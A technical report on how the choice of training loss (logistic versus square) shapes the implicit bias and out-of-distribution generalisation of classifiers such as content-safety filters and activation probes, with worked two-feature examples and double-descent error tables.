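# Does the training loss change how a classifier generalises on safety-relevant data?

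## What a training loss still decides after every training example is fitted

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the function, to reduce the training loss, which measures how much the function's output differs from the labels on a set of examples. Logistic loss is the usual choice for classification and square loss for predicting quantities, though square loss can also train a classifier. A large enough model can fit its training data perfectly under either loss, but two classifiers that make no training errors can still classify new inputs differently.

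Such disagreement matters for content filters, which monitor what goes into a language model or comes out of it and block harmful material. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic to a Claude model and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Suppose a developer trains two filters on the same labelled prompts, one with each loss, and both classify every prompt correctly. The developer can't use training errors to choose between them, yet one filter may later block a request that the other lets through.

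Filters that differ in much less than their loss already behave this way. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a detector of toxic text 40 times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 detectors whose error was close to that of a published reference model. On about 34% of the test texts at least two of the 35 gave opposite verdicts, and an average pair disagreed on 8.3%. Some of the disputed texts were ones on which human annotators had been unanimous. (These detectors were alike in accuracy; they did not all fit their training data perfectly.)

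### Scores, margins and the two losses

A two-way classifier turns each input into a single number, the score, and the sign of the score gives the prediction. For a filter, a positive score means harmful. In a linear classifier, the score is w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features x. The label y is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and the margin m is the label times the score. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the score moves further from zero on the correct side.

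Logistic loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−m)), and its multiclass version is called cross-entropy. Square loss is (1 − m)², which equals the squared error (y − score)² because y is +1 or −1.

| Margin | Verdict | Logistic loss | Square loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undecided | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | correct | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | correct, by more | 0.05 | 4 |

As the margin rises from 1 to 3, logistic loss falls by more than four fifths, while square loss rises from 0 to 4. Square loss is also 4 at a margin of −1, where the classification is wrong, so it penalises a very confident correct answer as much as that error.

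The operator of a filter cares most about how often its verdict is wrong, which neither number measures. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) separates the loss used in training from the loss used in testing, and shows that the same solution can predict label values badly and still classify well, so a filter with oddly sized scores may still work well.

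### Many perfect fits

Gradient descent is the standard way to minimise a loss. It starts from some initial weights, often random, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The path it takes hardly matters when only one set of weights minimises the loss, but a model with more parameters than training examples usually has infinitely many such sets. The overparameterisation ratio κ is the number of parameters p divided by the number of training examples n.

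A filter with two features can show the problem. The first feature is +1 if a prompt asks for dangerous instructions and −1 if it does not. The second is +1 if the prompt uses role-play wording and −1 if it does not. In the training data, every harmful prompt uses role-play and no harmless prompt does, so the inputs are (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the margin on every example is w₁ + w₂. Weights (1, 0), which use only the first feature, give a margin of 1, and so do weights (0, 1), which use only the second. A dangerous request without role-play wording has features (1, −1). The filter with weights (1, 0) scores it +1 and blocks it, while the filter with weights (0, 1) scores it −1 and lets it through.

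"Perfect fit" is a stricter standard in regression than in classification. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) defines a network as interpolating its data in regression if every output is within a small tolerance of the label value, such as a millionth. In classification, the correct class only has to get the highest score every time. Weights of (2, 1) in the example above give every prompt a margin of 3, which is a perfect fit in the classification sense but a poor one in the regression sense. Gradient descent on square loss would shrink those weights until the margins fell to 1, while on logistic loss it would keep enlarging them.

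Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic loss has no finite minimum when a linear classifier can separate the classes, because scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the loss. Training would therefore keep changing the weights indefinitely, even after the classifier gets every training example right. Doubling all the weights doesn't change any predicted class, so only the direction of the weight vector matters for classification, and that direction can keep changing.

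Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some perfect fits and not others, although no term in the loss requires it. When a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent from zero, logistic loss leads towards the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is the largest possible for its weight length. Square loss leads to the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of exactly 1. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the two can coincide. The loss is one of several factors that shape the bias. Soudry and colleagues note that replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, changes where training ends up, and *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) is about the optimiser's effect.

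Researchers disagree about how much implicit bias matters. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, takes the common view that most solutions that fit the training data generalise badly, but gradient methods find ones that generalise well. On this view, that is the likely reason why test error can fall a second time as a model grows past the point of perfect fit (double descent). The newest evidence against this view comes from Madhow and Wang, who consider a learner that uses no optimiser and instead draws a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the data perfectly. They prove that the random draw also generalises if some much smaller network explains the data, because a small network corresponds to an enormous volume of large networks that compute nearly the same function. This suggests that the loss and the optimiser may deserve less credit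 than they usually get. However, the theorem covers only error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, while filters have to handle inputs from other sources.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it meets in use. It causes errors largely through shortcut features, which predict the label in training but not reliably afterwards. Role-play wording is one in the example above. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a clearer example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, so a test set from the same source could not have exposed the shortcut. When the shapes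 moved to other positions, its accuracy dropped to that of guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

The same thing happens in safety classifiers. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC for one language model was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a detector could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy.

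Changing the loss can't remove every shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two situations. In the first, the shortcut carries information that the other features lack, so the most accurate classifier for such data has to use it. One example is the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions in a set of medical images. In the second, the training data don't determine whether the classifier should use the shortcut, because it can do equally well with or without it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline in this second situation underspecified. The loss can matter there, because something other than the data must determine which classifier training produces.

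There is also a plausible mechanism. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a network has used a shortcut to fit most of its examples, further training does little to make it learn anything else, because the loss on those examples has flattened. Logistic and square loss flatten at different margins. At a margin of 1, square loss has zero slope, while logistic loss still has about half the slope it has at a margin of 0.

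Here, a distribution is safety-relevant if errors on it let harm through, block legitimate use or reward bad conduct. Content filters risk both letting harm through and blocking legitimate use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) counts missed attacks and false alarms separately, and gives false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when setting the score above which a detector fires.

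Their detectors are activation probes. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is a linear classifier that takes as input the activations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes at some layer. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Developers usually train them with logistic loss. Kramár and colleagues found that probes were fragile when prompts were much longer than those in training. Changing the monitored model can also shift a probe's inputs, so *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests whether a probe for harmful prompts stays accurate on a model's successors.

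The remaining risk comes from reward models, which score a language model's responses. Developers train a reward model on human ratings or preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, so it learns the wrong behaviour when the scores are wrong.

### What a "yes" would require

For the training loss to matter to safety by this route, four things have to be true:

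1. Changing the loss changes the solution that training reaches.
2. The new solution gives different verdicts on some inputs.
3. The verdicts differ on shifted, safety-relevant data.
4. The difference is large beside the effects of other choices, such as the random seed.

Changing the loss can change the weights without changing how the classifier generalises. Two linear classifiers whose weight vectors differ only in length classify every input the same way. If the vectors differ in direction, how often the classifiers disagree depends on where the inputs lie. For inputs spread evenly in all directions, two classifiers whose weight vectors are at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of them, so at 18 degrees they disagree on one input in ten. Real inputs are not spread evenly, and those from a shifted distribution may fall mostly inside or outside the region where the classifiers disagree.

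It is easy to forget to compare the effect of the loss with the effect of the random seed, and the two-feature filter shows how this can lead to a wrong conclusion. Every training prompt there moves both weights by the same amount under either loss, so the gap w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. That gap is the filter's score for the plainly worded dangerous request. Under either loss, a filter that starts from (0.2, 0) therefore blocks the request, while one that starts from (0, 0.2) lets it through. Someone who trained one filter with each loss, from different random starts, could easily see them disagree and wrongly blame the loss. The 8.3% disagreement that Gomez and colleagues measured between pairs of detectors gives a fair idea of how much to expect when the loss stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found enough variation between probes with different starting values that they recommend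 training many and picking the best.

A proof can establish that two losses lead to different solutions, or to the same one, but only under its assumptions, which typically include a linear model and training that never stops. Exact error formulas also give the size of the effect. For example, Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, calculate exactly how well different interpolating solutions generalise when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Such a formula can cover shifted data if its model of the data includes the shift, but real prompts may not resemble that model.

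Controlled experiments can test the whole chain on real networks by changing the loss while holding the data, architecture and tuning effort fixed. They need several seeds for each loss and suitable test data. D'Amour and colleagues describe three suitable types of stress test: accuracy on separate subgroups, accuracy on data from a changed source, and matched pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. The experiments establish results only for the networks and datasets they use.

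Observations of deployed or published classifiers are the closest evidence to practice, but they are also the weakest evidence about cause. Fomin's AUC figures of 0.996 and 0.912 show how much a shift can reduce performance, but both come from logistic regression with an added penalty on large weights, so they cannot show whether performance would have fallen less with square loss. In *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, Lai and Muthukumar (2023) call the picture of how losses compare "mixed and incomplete". They note that square loss competes well with cross-entropy in large experiments, but that theory directly links only cross-entropy and its close relatives to large margins. They add that researchers have been designing losses quite different from both for data from outside the training distribution.

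## Where gradient descent ends up under each loss in a linear classifier

For linear classifiers, we can work out exactly which perfect fit each loss leads to. To state the results more briefly, we write z for a training input x multiplied by its label y, which is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The margin is then w·z for both classes. A harmful prompt with features (1, 1) and a harmless prompt with features (−1, −1) both have z = (1, 1), so a classifier without an intercept (a constant added to the score) gets both right or both wrong.

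### The two limits

Assume that the data are linearly separable, which means that some weight vector gives every training example a positive margin. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t small steps of gradient descent on logistic loss, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with w·z ≥ 1 for every training example, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Since log t grows faster than the remainder in either case, the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, because finding the shortest vector whose margins are all at least 1 is equivalent to maximising the smallest margin at a fixed length. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) reaches the same limit by a different proof, which also covers data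 that no linear classifier can separate.

Square loss leads to the minimum-norm interpolator if the weights start at zero and some weight vector gives every example a margin of exactly 1. Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, put the two limits side by side, and they differ in a single symbol:

- Logistic loss: the direction of the shortest w with w·z ≥ 1 for every example.
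- Square loss: the shortest w with w·z = 1 for every example.

An example far on the correct side of the boundary exceeds the margin the inequality requires, so it doesn't affect the logistic solution, but it does affect the square-loss solution, which has to bring its margin down to 1. The two solutions coincide when the maximum-margin classifier gives every example the same margin. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that this is likely with enough overparameterisation.

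The difference comes from the multiple of each training vector z that a gradient step adds to the weights. For step size η and an example with current margin m, this multiple is η/(1 + exp(m)) under logistic loss and 2η(1 − m) under square loss.

The logistic multiple is always positive, and once m is large it shrinks by a factor of about e for each further unit of margin. An example with a margin of 5 therefore contributes about 22,000 times as much to the step as one with a margin of 15. Late in training, nearly all the change in the weights comes from the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, and the weights become a sum of positive multiples of these. Soudry and colleagues point out in their proof sketch that this condition identifies the solution of the maximum-margin problem.

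Under square loss, each gradient descent step adds a multiple of every training vector to the weights. The multiple is positive when the example's margin is below 1, zero at 1 and negative above it. Weights that start at zero are therefore always a sum of multiples of the training vectors. Suppose they reach a vector w* that gives every example a margin of 1. Any other vector that does this has the form w* + u, where u·z = 0 for every training vector z. Since u is perpendicular to all the training vectors, it is also perpendicular to w*. By Pythagoras, |w* + u|² = |w*|² + |u|², so w* is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of 1.

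The same argument shows that the starting weights matter, because no step under either loss can change the part of them that is perpendicular to all the training data. In the role-play filter from the previous section, square loss leads to weights of (0.6, 0.4) from a start at (0.2, 0), but to (0.5, 0.5) from a start at zero. Under logistic loss, the start at (0.2, 0) also leaves a difference of 0.2 between the two weights, but the weights grow until that difference is negligible relative to the length of the weight vector. The start still determined how that filter classified the plainly worded request, but only because the request, (1, −1), is exactly perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction, (1, 1), which the weights approach. For inputs that are not perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction, the influence of the start eventually disappears under logistic loss, whereas under square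 loss it can last forever.

### Two examples worked by hand

Both examples below have two training vectors z and no intercept. The first coordinate is the feature the developer wants the classifier to use, and the second is a shortcut feature.

**Example A** has training vectors (1, 0) and (3, 1). For logistic loss, the constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that meets both is (1, 0), because w₁ ≥ 1 requires a length of at least 1. It gives margins of 1 and 3, so the logistic classifier gives the shortcut zero weight. For square loss, the constraints are w₁ = 1 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 1, which give (1, −2). The shortcut gets a large negative weight even though it never pointed to the wrong class in training, because that is the only way to bring the margin on (3, 1) down from 3 to 1.

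In a test input with z = (1, 1), the shortcut is as strong as the intended feature. The logistic classifier gives this input a margin of 1 and the square-loss classifier gives it 1 − 2 = −1, so only the logistic classifier labels it correctly.

**Example B** has training vectors (1, 1) and (1, 3). The shortest vector with w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which also satisfies w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, with a margin of 2. Logistic loss therefore puts equal weight on the shortcut and the intended feature. Square loss is minimised when both margins equal 1, and solving w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 gives (1, 0). Only the shortcut differs between the two training vectors, so the margins can be equal only if the shortcut has no weight.

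On a test input with z = (1, −3), where the shortcut points strongly to the wrong class, the logistic margin is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and the square-loss margin is 1, so this time only the square-loss classifier is right.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Training vectors | (1, 0) and (3, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 3) |
| Logistic limit (direction) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Square-loss limit | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
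| Test vector | (1, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Logistic margin on the test vector | 1, right | −1, wrong |
| Square-loss margin on the test vector | −1, wrong | 1, right |

Neither loss is safer in general, because requiring equal margins forces the classifier to use the shortcut in Example A but prevents it from doing so in Example B. Any claim that one loss resists shortcuts better needs an assumption about how the shortcut and the intended feature vary across the training data. The examples don't show which situation is more common in real data, because both were easy to construct.

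The square-loss limits are weighted sums of training vectors. In Example A, (1, −2) is 7 times (1, 0) minus 2 times (3, 1), and in Example B, (1, 0) is 1.5 times (1, 1) minus 0.5 times (1, 3). In both, square loss ends up subtracting an example that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin, which logistic loss never does.

### How long the limits take to appear

These are limits, and a real training run stops before reaching them. Soudry and colleagues show that the logistic loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but that for almost all datasets the distance between the weight direction and the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t. At that rate, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. They also construct an example showing that these rates can't be improved in general, apart from possible log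 log t factors.

Gradient descent reaches its limit much faster under square loss. Let r be the vector of residuals 1 − m, one for each training example, and let K be the matrix of inner products between the training vectors. One gradient step replaces r with (I − 2ηK)r, so the residual along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by 1 − 2ηλ at every step. The error shrinks geometrically as long as η is below 1/λ for the largest eigenvalue, and the smallest eigenvalue determines how fast. In Example A the eigenvalues are about 10.9 and 0.09, so with η = 0.05 the slower part of the error halves every 75 steps. In Example B they are about 11.7 and 0.34, and the slower part halves every 20 steps.

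A square-loss classifier may therefore be practically at its limit while a logistic classifier trained for the same number of steps is still turning towards its own. How much this matters depends on how close the logistic classifier gets early on. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) reports simulations in which the weights line up with the maximum-margin direction long before they stop growing, and proves a weak version of this for the closely related exponential loss, exp(−m). The proof guarantees fast alignment only up to a cosine of roughly √γ, where γ is the maximum margin for inputs scaled to length at most 1. For γ = 0.25 that is an angle of 60 degrees, and two classifiers that far apart would disagree on a third of evenly spread inputs. The alignment in the simulations looks much closer than the proof guarantees.

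As the weights slowly grow, every wrong score becomes more wrong, so the logistic loss on held-out data rises roughly like log t even if the number of errors falls. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Someone who watched only the validation loss would have stopped too early, although there was little accuracy left to gain by then.

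### The first step is the same

When the weights are zero, every margin is 0, so the logistic multiple is η/2 for every example and the square-loss multiple is 2η. Under both losses, the first step therefore goes in the direction of the sum of the training vectors. After that step, the two weight vectors differ only in length, so the two classifiers classify every input the same way.

In Example A the sum is (4, 1), and in Example B it is (2, 4). Each sum already classifies both of its training vectors correctly, so in terms of classification, the classifiers fit the data perfectly before the choice of loss has changed any of their predicted labels.

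Stopping this early does not protect against shortcuts. In Example A, the direction (4, 1) classifies the test vector correctly, with a margin proportional to 5. But in Example B, the direction (2, 4) puts twice as much weight on the shortcut as on the intended feature and misclassifies the test vector, with a margin proportional to −10.

Every logistic step adds positive multiples of the training vectors. In Example A, both training vectors have positive inner products with the test vector (1 and 4), so the logistic classifier classifies it correctly at every step. In Example B, the inner products are −2 and −8, so it is wrong at every step. With the square loss and η = 0.05, the prediction goes from right to wrong at step 42 in Example A, and from wrong to right at step 19 in Example B. Early stopping, before the switch, makes the square-loss prediction match the logistic one, which helps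 in Example A and hurts in Example B.

A penalty on large weights has much the same effect. A strong penalty keeps the weights small and the margins near 0, where both losses are close to linear, so both solutions point roughly along the sum of the training vectors. If the penalty is λ|w|², the square-loss solution is proportional to (1 + 4λ, λ − 2) in Example A and to (4 + 2λ, 4λ) in Example B. It starts to classify the test vector correctly in Example A once λ exceeds 0.2, and starts to misclassify the one in Example B once λ exceeds 0.4. The penalty never changes how the logistic solution classifies either test vector, because that solution is still a sum of positive multiples of the training vectors.

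*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) makes the link between stopping early and adding a penalty more precise. It matches each point on the path of gradient descent with a penalised solution, and proves that the two differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. It also gives a reason to stop early that is unrelated to shortcuts. In a broad class of problems with noisy labels, any classifier that fits the training data perfectly needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time needs only polynomially many. This result covers the classifiers that gradient descent converges to under both losses, so in those problems the choice of loss matters less than the decision to stop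 early. However, the stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems behind the two limits assume a classifier that is linear in fixed features, no penalty on the weights, small steps and training that continues indefinitely. A linear probe meets the first condition, since the network that supplies its activations does not change while the probe trains, but it often fails the others. Developers commonly add a penalty and stop after a limited number of steps, and in the examples above both choices make the classifiers trained under the two losses more similar. Soudry and colleagues note that logistic loss with a penalty still gives the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero, but a penalty of fixed size generally gives a different direction.

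The usual way to include an intercept b is to give every input an extra feature that always equals 1. The logistic theorem still applies to the extended inputs, but the limit then minimises |w|² + b², whereas a standard support vector machine minimises |w|² alone. Logistic regression with an intercept can therefore end up with a different solution from an off-the-shelf support vector machine.

### Large steps

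The step-size condition is the easiest to relax for logistic loss. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction with any constant step size, even when the loss goes up and down on the way. Their proof requires the support vectors to span the data, which they don't in either example above, because each has only one support vector in two dimensions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues state a version that requires only that the training vectors be linearly independent. That condition holds in both examples, and it typically holds when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. With exponential loss, gradient descent has the same limit as with logistic loss when steps are small, but Wu, Braverman and Lee show that it can diverge when they are large. With square loss, it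 also diverges once η passes a threshold set by the largest eigenvalue of K. This threshold is about 0.09 in both examples.

Most work since 2025 has been about the speed of convergence. In *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) increased the step size as the loss fell. After 1/γ² steps, where γ is the margin, the average of the weights so far has an arbitrarily low loss if the base step size is large enough. For a margin of 0.1, that is 100 steps. They also proved that no method of this general kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor on the hardest datasets.

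Constant steps are nearly as good. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) showed that a step size of 1/ε brings the loss down to ε in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log(1/ε). The main obstacle is an initial phase in which the loss may oscillate. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) showed that, with n examples, d features and step size η, the worst-case length of this phase grows like (log η) raised to the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. This disproved a conjecture that the length has a bound independent of η.

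Musat and Boumal (2026) prove in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* that about 4n/γ² steps are enough to reach any target loss. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' result, because Musat and Boumal fix the dataset and then increase the step size, while Wen and colleagues allow the worst dataset to change with the step size.

Musat and Boumal's proof also shows why we can learn little from these results about which classifier gradient descent finds. As the step size grows, gradient descent on logistic loss turns into a version of the perceptron algorithm, which corrects the weights using the examples it gets wrong and stops when there are none left. *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (2024) had already made this connection for two classes. The perceptron's final classifier gets every training example right, but it need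 not be close to the maximum-margin classifier.

Example A shows that a very low logistic loss is not evidence that a classifier is close to the maximum-margin direction. With η = 100, the first logistic step takes the weights to (200, 50), where the margins are 200 and 650. The loss is about exp(−200), and the next step would change the weights by about 10⁻⁸⁵, which is too small to register in sixteen-digit arithmetic. The classifier is stuck in the direction (4, 1), 14 degrees from the maximum-margin direction (1, 0). In Example B it is stuck in the direction (2, 4), 18 degrees from that example's maximum-margin direction. The theorem about the limit still holds, but no real training run would reach that limit.

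### Other optimisers

In Soudry and colleagues' simulations, adding momentum to gradient descent or computing each step from a random part of the data made no visible difference to the direction of the weights. Adam did change the direction, and it had still not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes through a small dataset in which one feature had a much larger scale than the other.

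As Bao summarises, other optimisers usually maximise the margin too, but for a different measure of the length of the weights. For example, one optimiser uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount at each step. The matching measure of length is the size of the largest weight. On logistic loss in Example A, both weights always increase, so this optimiser moves in the direction (1, 1) and the classifier relies on the shortcut as much as on the intended feature. Gradient descent on the same loss produces a classifier that ignores the shortcut, so the two classifiers give the test vector (1, −2) opposite labels. With square loss, the choice of optimiser doesn't change the final weights in this example, because only one weight vector gives both training vectors a margin of exactly 1.

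The measure of length may not be enough to identify the limit. In Example A, if neither weight may exceed 1 in size, the smallest margin can be at most 1, and every vector (1, w₂) with w₂ between −1 and 1 achieves this. The same problem arises for spectral descent, an idealised form of Muon, a recent optimiser for large neural networks. Spectral descent applies to weights arranged in a matrix, and it rescales the gradient matrix so that all its non-zero singular values (its strengths along different directions) become equal. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* shows that spectral descent maximises the margin when length is measured by the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, point out that several classifiers can share that maximum and identify which one spectral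 descent selects.

They did so for a linear classifier whose inputs are matrices and whose training labels are partly wrong. Each input contains a signal common to its class and a pattern of its own. The classifier can use this pattern to memorise a wrong label, but the pattern is useless on new data. (Braun and colleagues call these patterns shortcuts, but unlike the shortcut features in this report, they are not correlated with the label in training.) One simulation compared spectral descent with gradient descent on exponential loss, using 100 examples that each had a 45% chance of a wrong label. When the patterns all shared one direction, spectral descent classified new inputs almost perfectly, while gradient descent did little better than guessing. Gradient descent did substantially better than spectral descent when the patterns were spread over many directions.

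Thus the optimiser alone can determine whether a linear classifier generalises. Which optimiser is better depends on the structure of the data, as does which loss is better in Examples A and B. If an experiment changes the loss and the optimiser together, the result can't be attributed to either. Even fixing the optimiser and training until the fit is perfect isn't enough, because Braun and colleagues prove that a single step of spectral descent can already fit all the wrong labels and still generalise well, while further training can move the classifier to a direction with a much higher error rate.

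## Double descent under logistic and square loss

Examples A and B each had two hand-picked training vectors, so they show that the loss can change a verdict but not how often it does. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) works out the error rate of gradient descent on logistic loss when the data are random. Kini and Thrampoulidis do the same for square loss. Both papers use the same kinds of data and the same measure of error, so their curves can be compared directly.

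### Random data with hidden features

Every input has d features with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the papers generate labels in two ways. In the Gaussian mixture, a possibly biased coin toss picks the label. The features then scatter around a mean vector η₀ if the label is +1, or around −η₀ if it is −1. In the logistic model, the features come first, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−η₀·x)), so an input near the boundary can get either label.

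The classifier sees only the first p of the d features. The signal strength s is the length of the part of η₀ for those features, and r is the length of all of η₀. In the mixture, even someone who knew η₀ exactly but saw only those p features would misclassify a fraction Q(s) of new inputs, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. For s = 2, this error rate is 2.3%.

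The formulas hold in the limit where n, p and d grow together at fixed ratios. Chance differences between training sets then average out, so each value of κ = p/n has a single error rate. As p grows, the classifier has more weights to estimate from the same examples, but its features also contain more of the signal. One version of the model spreads the signal evenly over the features, while another sets s² = r²(1 − (1 + κ)^(−γ)), so the first features carry most of the signal, especially when γ is large.

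### Two thresholds

Square loss reaches zero when some weight vector w satisfies w·z = 1 for all n examples, which is a system of n equations in p unknowns. When p is at least n, Gaussian training vectors are linearly independent, so the system has a solution for any labels. When p is smaller than n, it almost never has one. The threshold is therefore κ = 1, regardless of the signal strength or how the labels are generated.

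Logistic loss changes regime at a smaller κ than square loss, at the point where a linear classifier can first separate the classes. Below that value, the loss has a minimum at finite weights and gradient descent converges to it. Once the classes are separable, gradient descent converges towards the maximum-margin direction instead.

Separating the classes only requires every margin to be positive, which is more likely when the feature predicts the label. Take one feature and two examples, so that κ = 1/2. A single weight can classify both examples correctly if their values of z have the same sign. If the labels are unrelated to the feature, this happens half the time. In a mixture with s = 2, each z is positive with probability 97.7%, so the signs agree about 96% of the time. Giving both examples a margin of exactly 1 would require identical values of z, which has probability zero in both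 cases.

For large n and p, the chance of separating the classes jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at a sharp threshold. When the labels carry no signal, this threshold is two examples per feature, or κ = 1/2, a result that Chen and El Alaoui (2026) credit to Cover in *How abundant are good interpolators?*. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) gives a quick argument for the factor of two. Each example has an even chance of already having zero loss, in which case it imposes no constraint, so only about half of the n examples constrain the fit.

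Deng and colleagues proved that a signal pushes the threshold below 1/2. For the mixture with a fixed s, it is

κ* = min over t of E[min(0, √(1 + t²)·G + ts)²],

where G is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it. This gives 0.5 for s = 0, 0.27 for s = 1 and 0.048 for s = 2. In the last case, a linear classifier can separate about 20 examples per feature.

A square-loss classifier can also classify every training example correctly before κ reaches 1, because matching a label's sign is easier than matching its exact value. In Kini and Thrampoulidis's simulations, training errors vanished at a different point from the threshold. Test error peaks where the classifier begins to fit the label values exactly, so a developer who watches only training errors may not anticipate the peak.

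### Error rates for one signal strength

For square loss on the mixture, Kini and Thrampoulidis proved that the test error converges to Q(s/√(1 + ρ²)), with

- ρ² = κ(1 + s²)/((1 − κ)s²) when κ < 1,
- ρ² = (κ² + s²)/((κ − 1)s²) when κ > 1.

The trained weight vector has a useful part of length μ along the true mean and a random part of length α perpendicular to it, with ρ = α/μ. The score on a new z then has mean μs and standard deviation √(μ² + α²), which gives the formula.

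Deng and colleagues express the error of the maximum-margin classifier through a pair of equations that must be solved numerically. The table below sets s = 2 in both results. With s fixed, a larger κ means fewer training examples for the same features. The last column is for a classifier that takes one gradient step from zero, along the sum of the training vectors. That sum has a useful part of length ns and a random part of length about √(np), so ρ² = κ/s².

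| κ = p/n | Square loss, fully trained | Logistic loss, fully trained | First step only, either loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| 1.1 | 29.7% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% |

At κ = 1 the square-loss classifier does no better than guessing at any signal strength, because the random part of its weight vector becomes far larger than the useful part. As κ falls from 2 to 1.01, the length of the useful part rises from 0.33 to 0.40, while that of the random part rises from 0.47 to 4.5. When there are barely enough weights to solve the equations, some combinations of the training vectors nearly cancel, and only very large weights can bring every margin to exactly 1. Those weights depend on the noise in the particular training set. With more features,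 there are many exact solutions, and the shortest one no longer needs such large weights.

The logistic column has no peak. The classifier only has to keep its margins above a minimum, so it can leave an example that is hard to fit exactly at a margin of 3 or 4 and doesn't need the large cancelling weights.

Square loss is better at κ = 0.1 and stays ahead until κ is about a third. The logistic classifier already separates the training data once κ exceeds 0.048. A likely reason for square loss's advantage is that the maximum-margin solution does not depend on examples far from the boundary, which in this mixture are as informative about η₀ as the rest.

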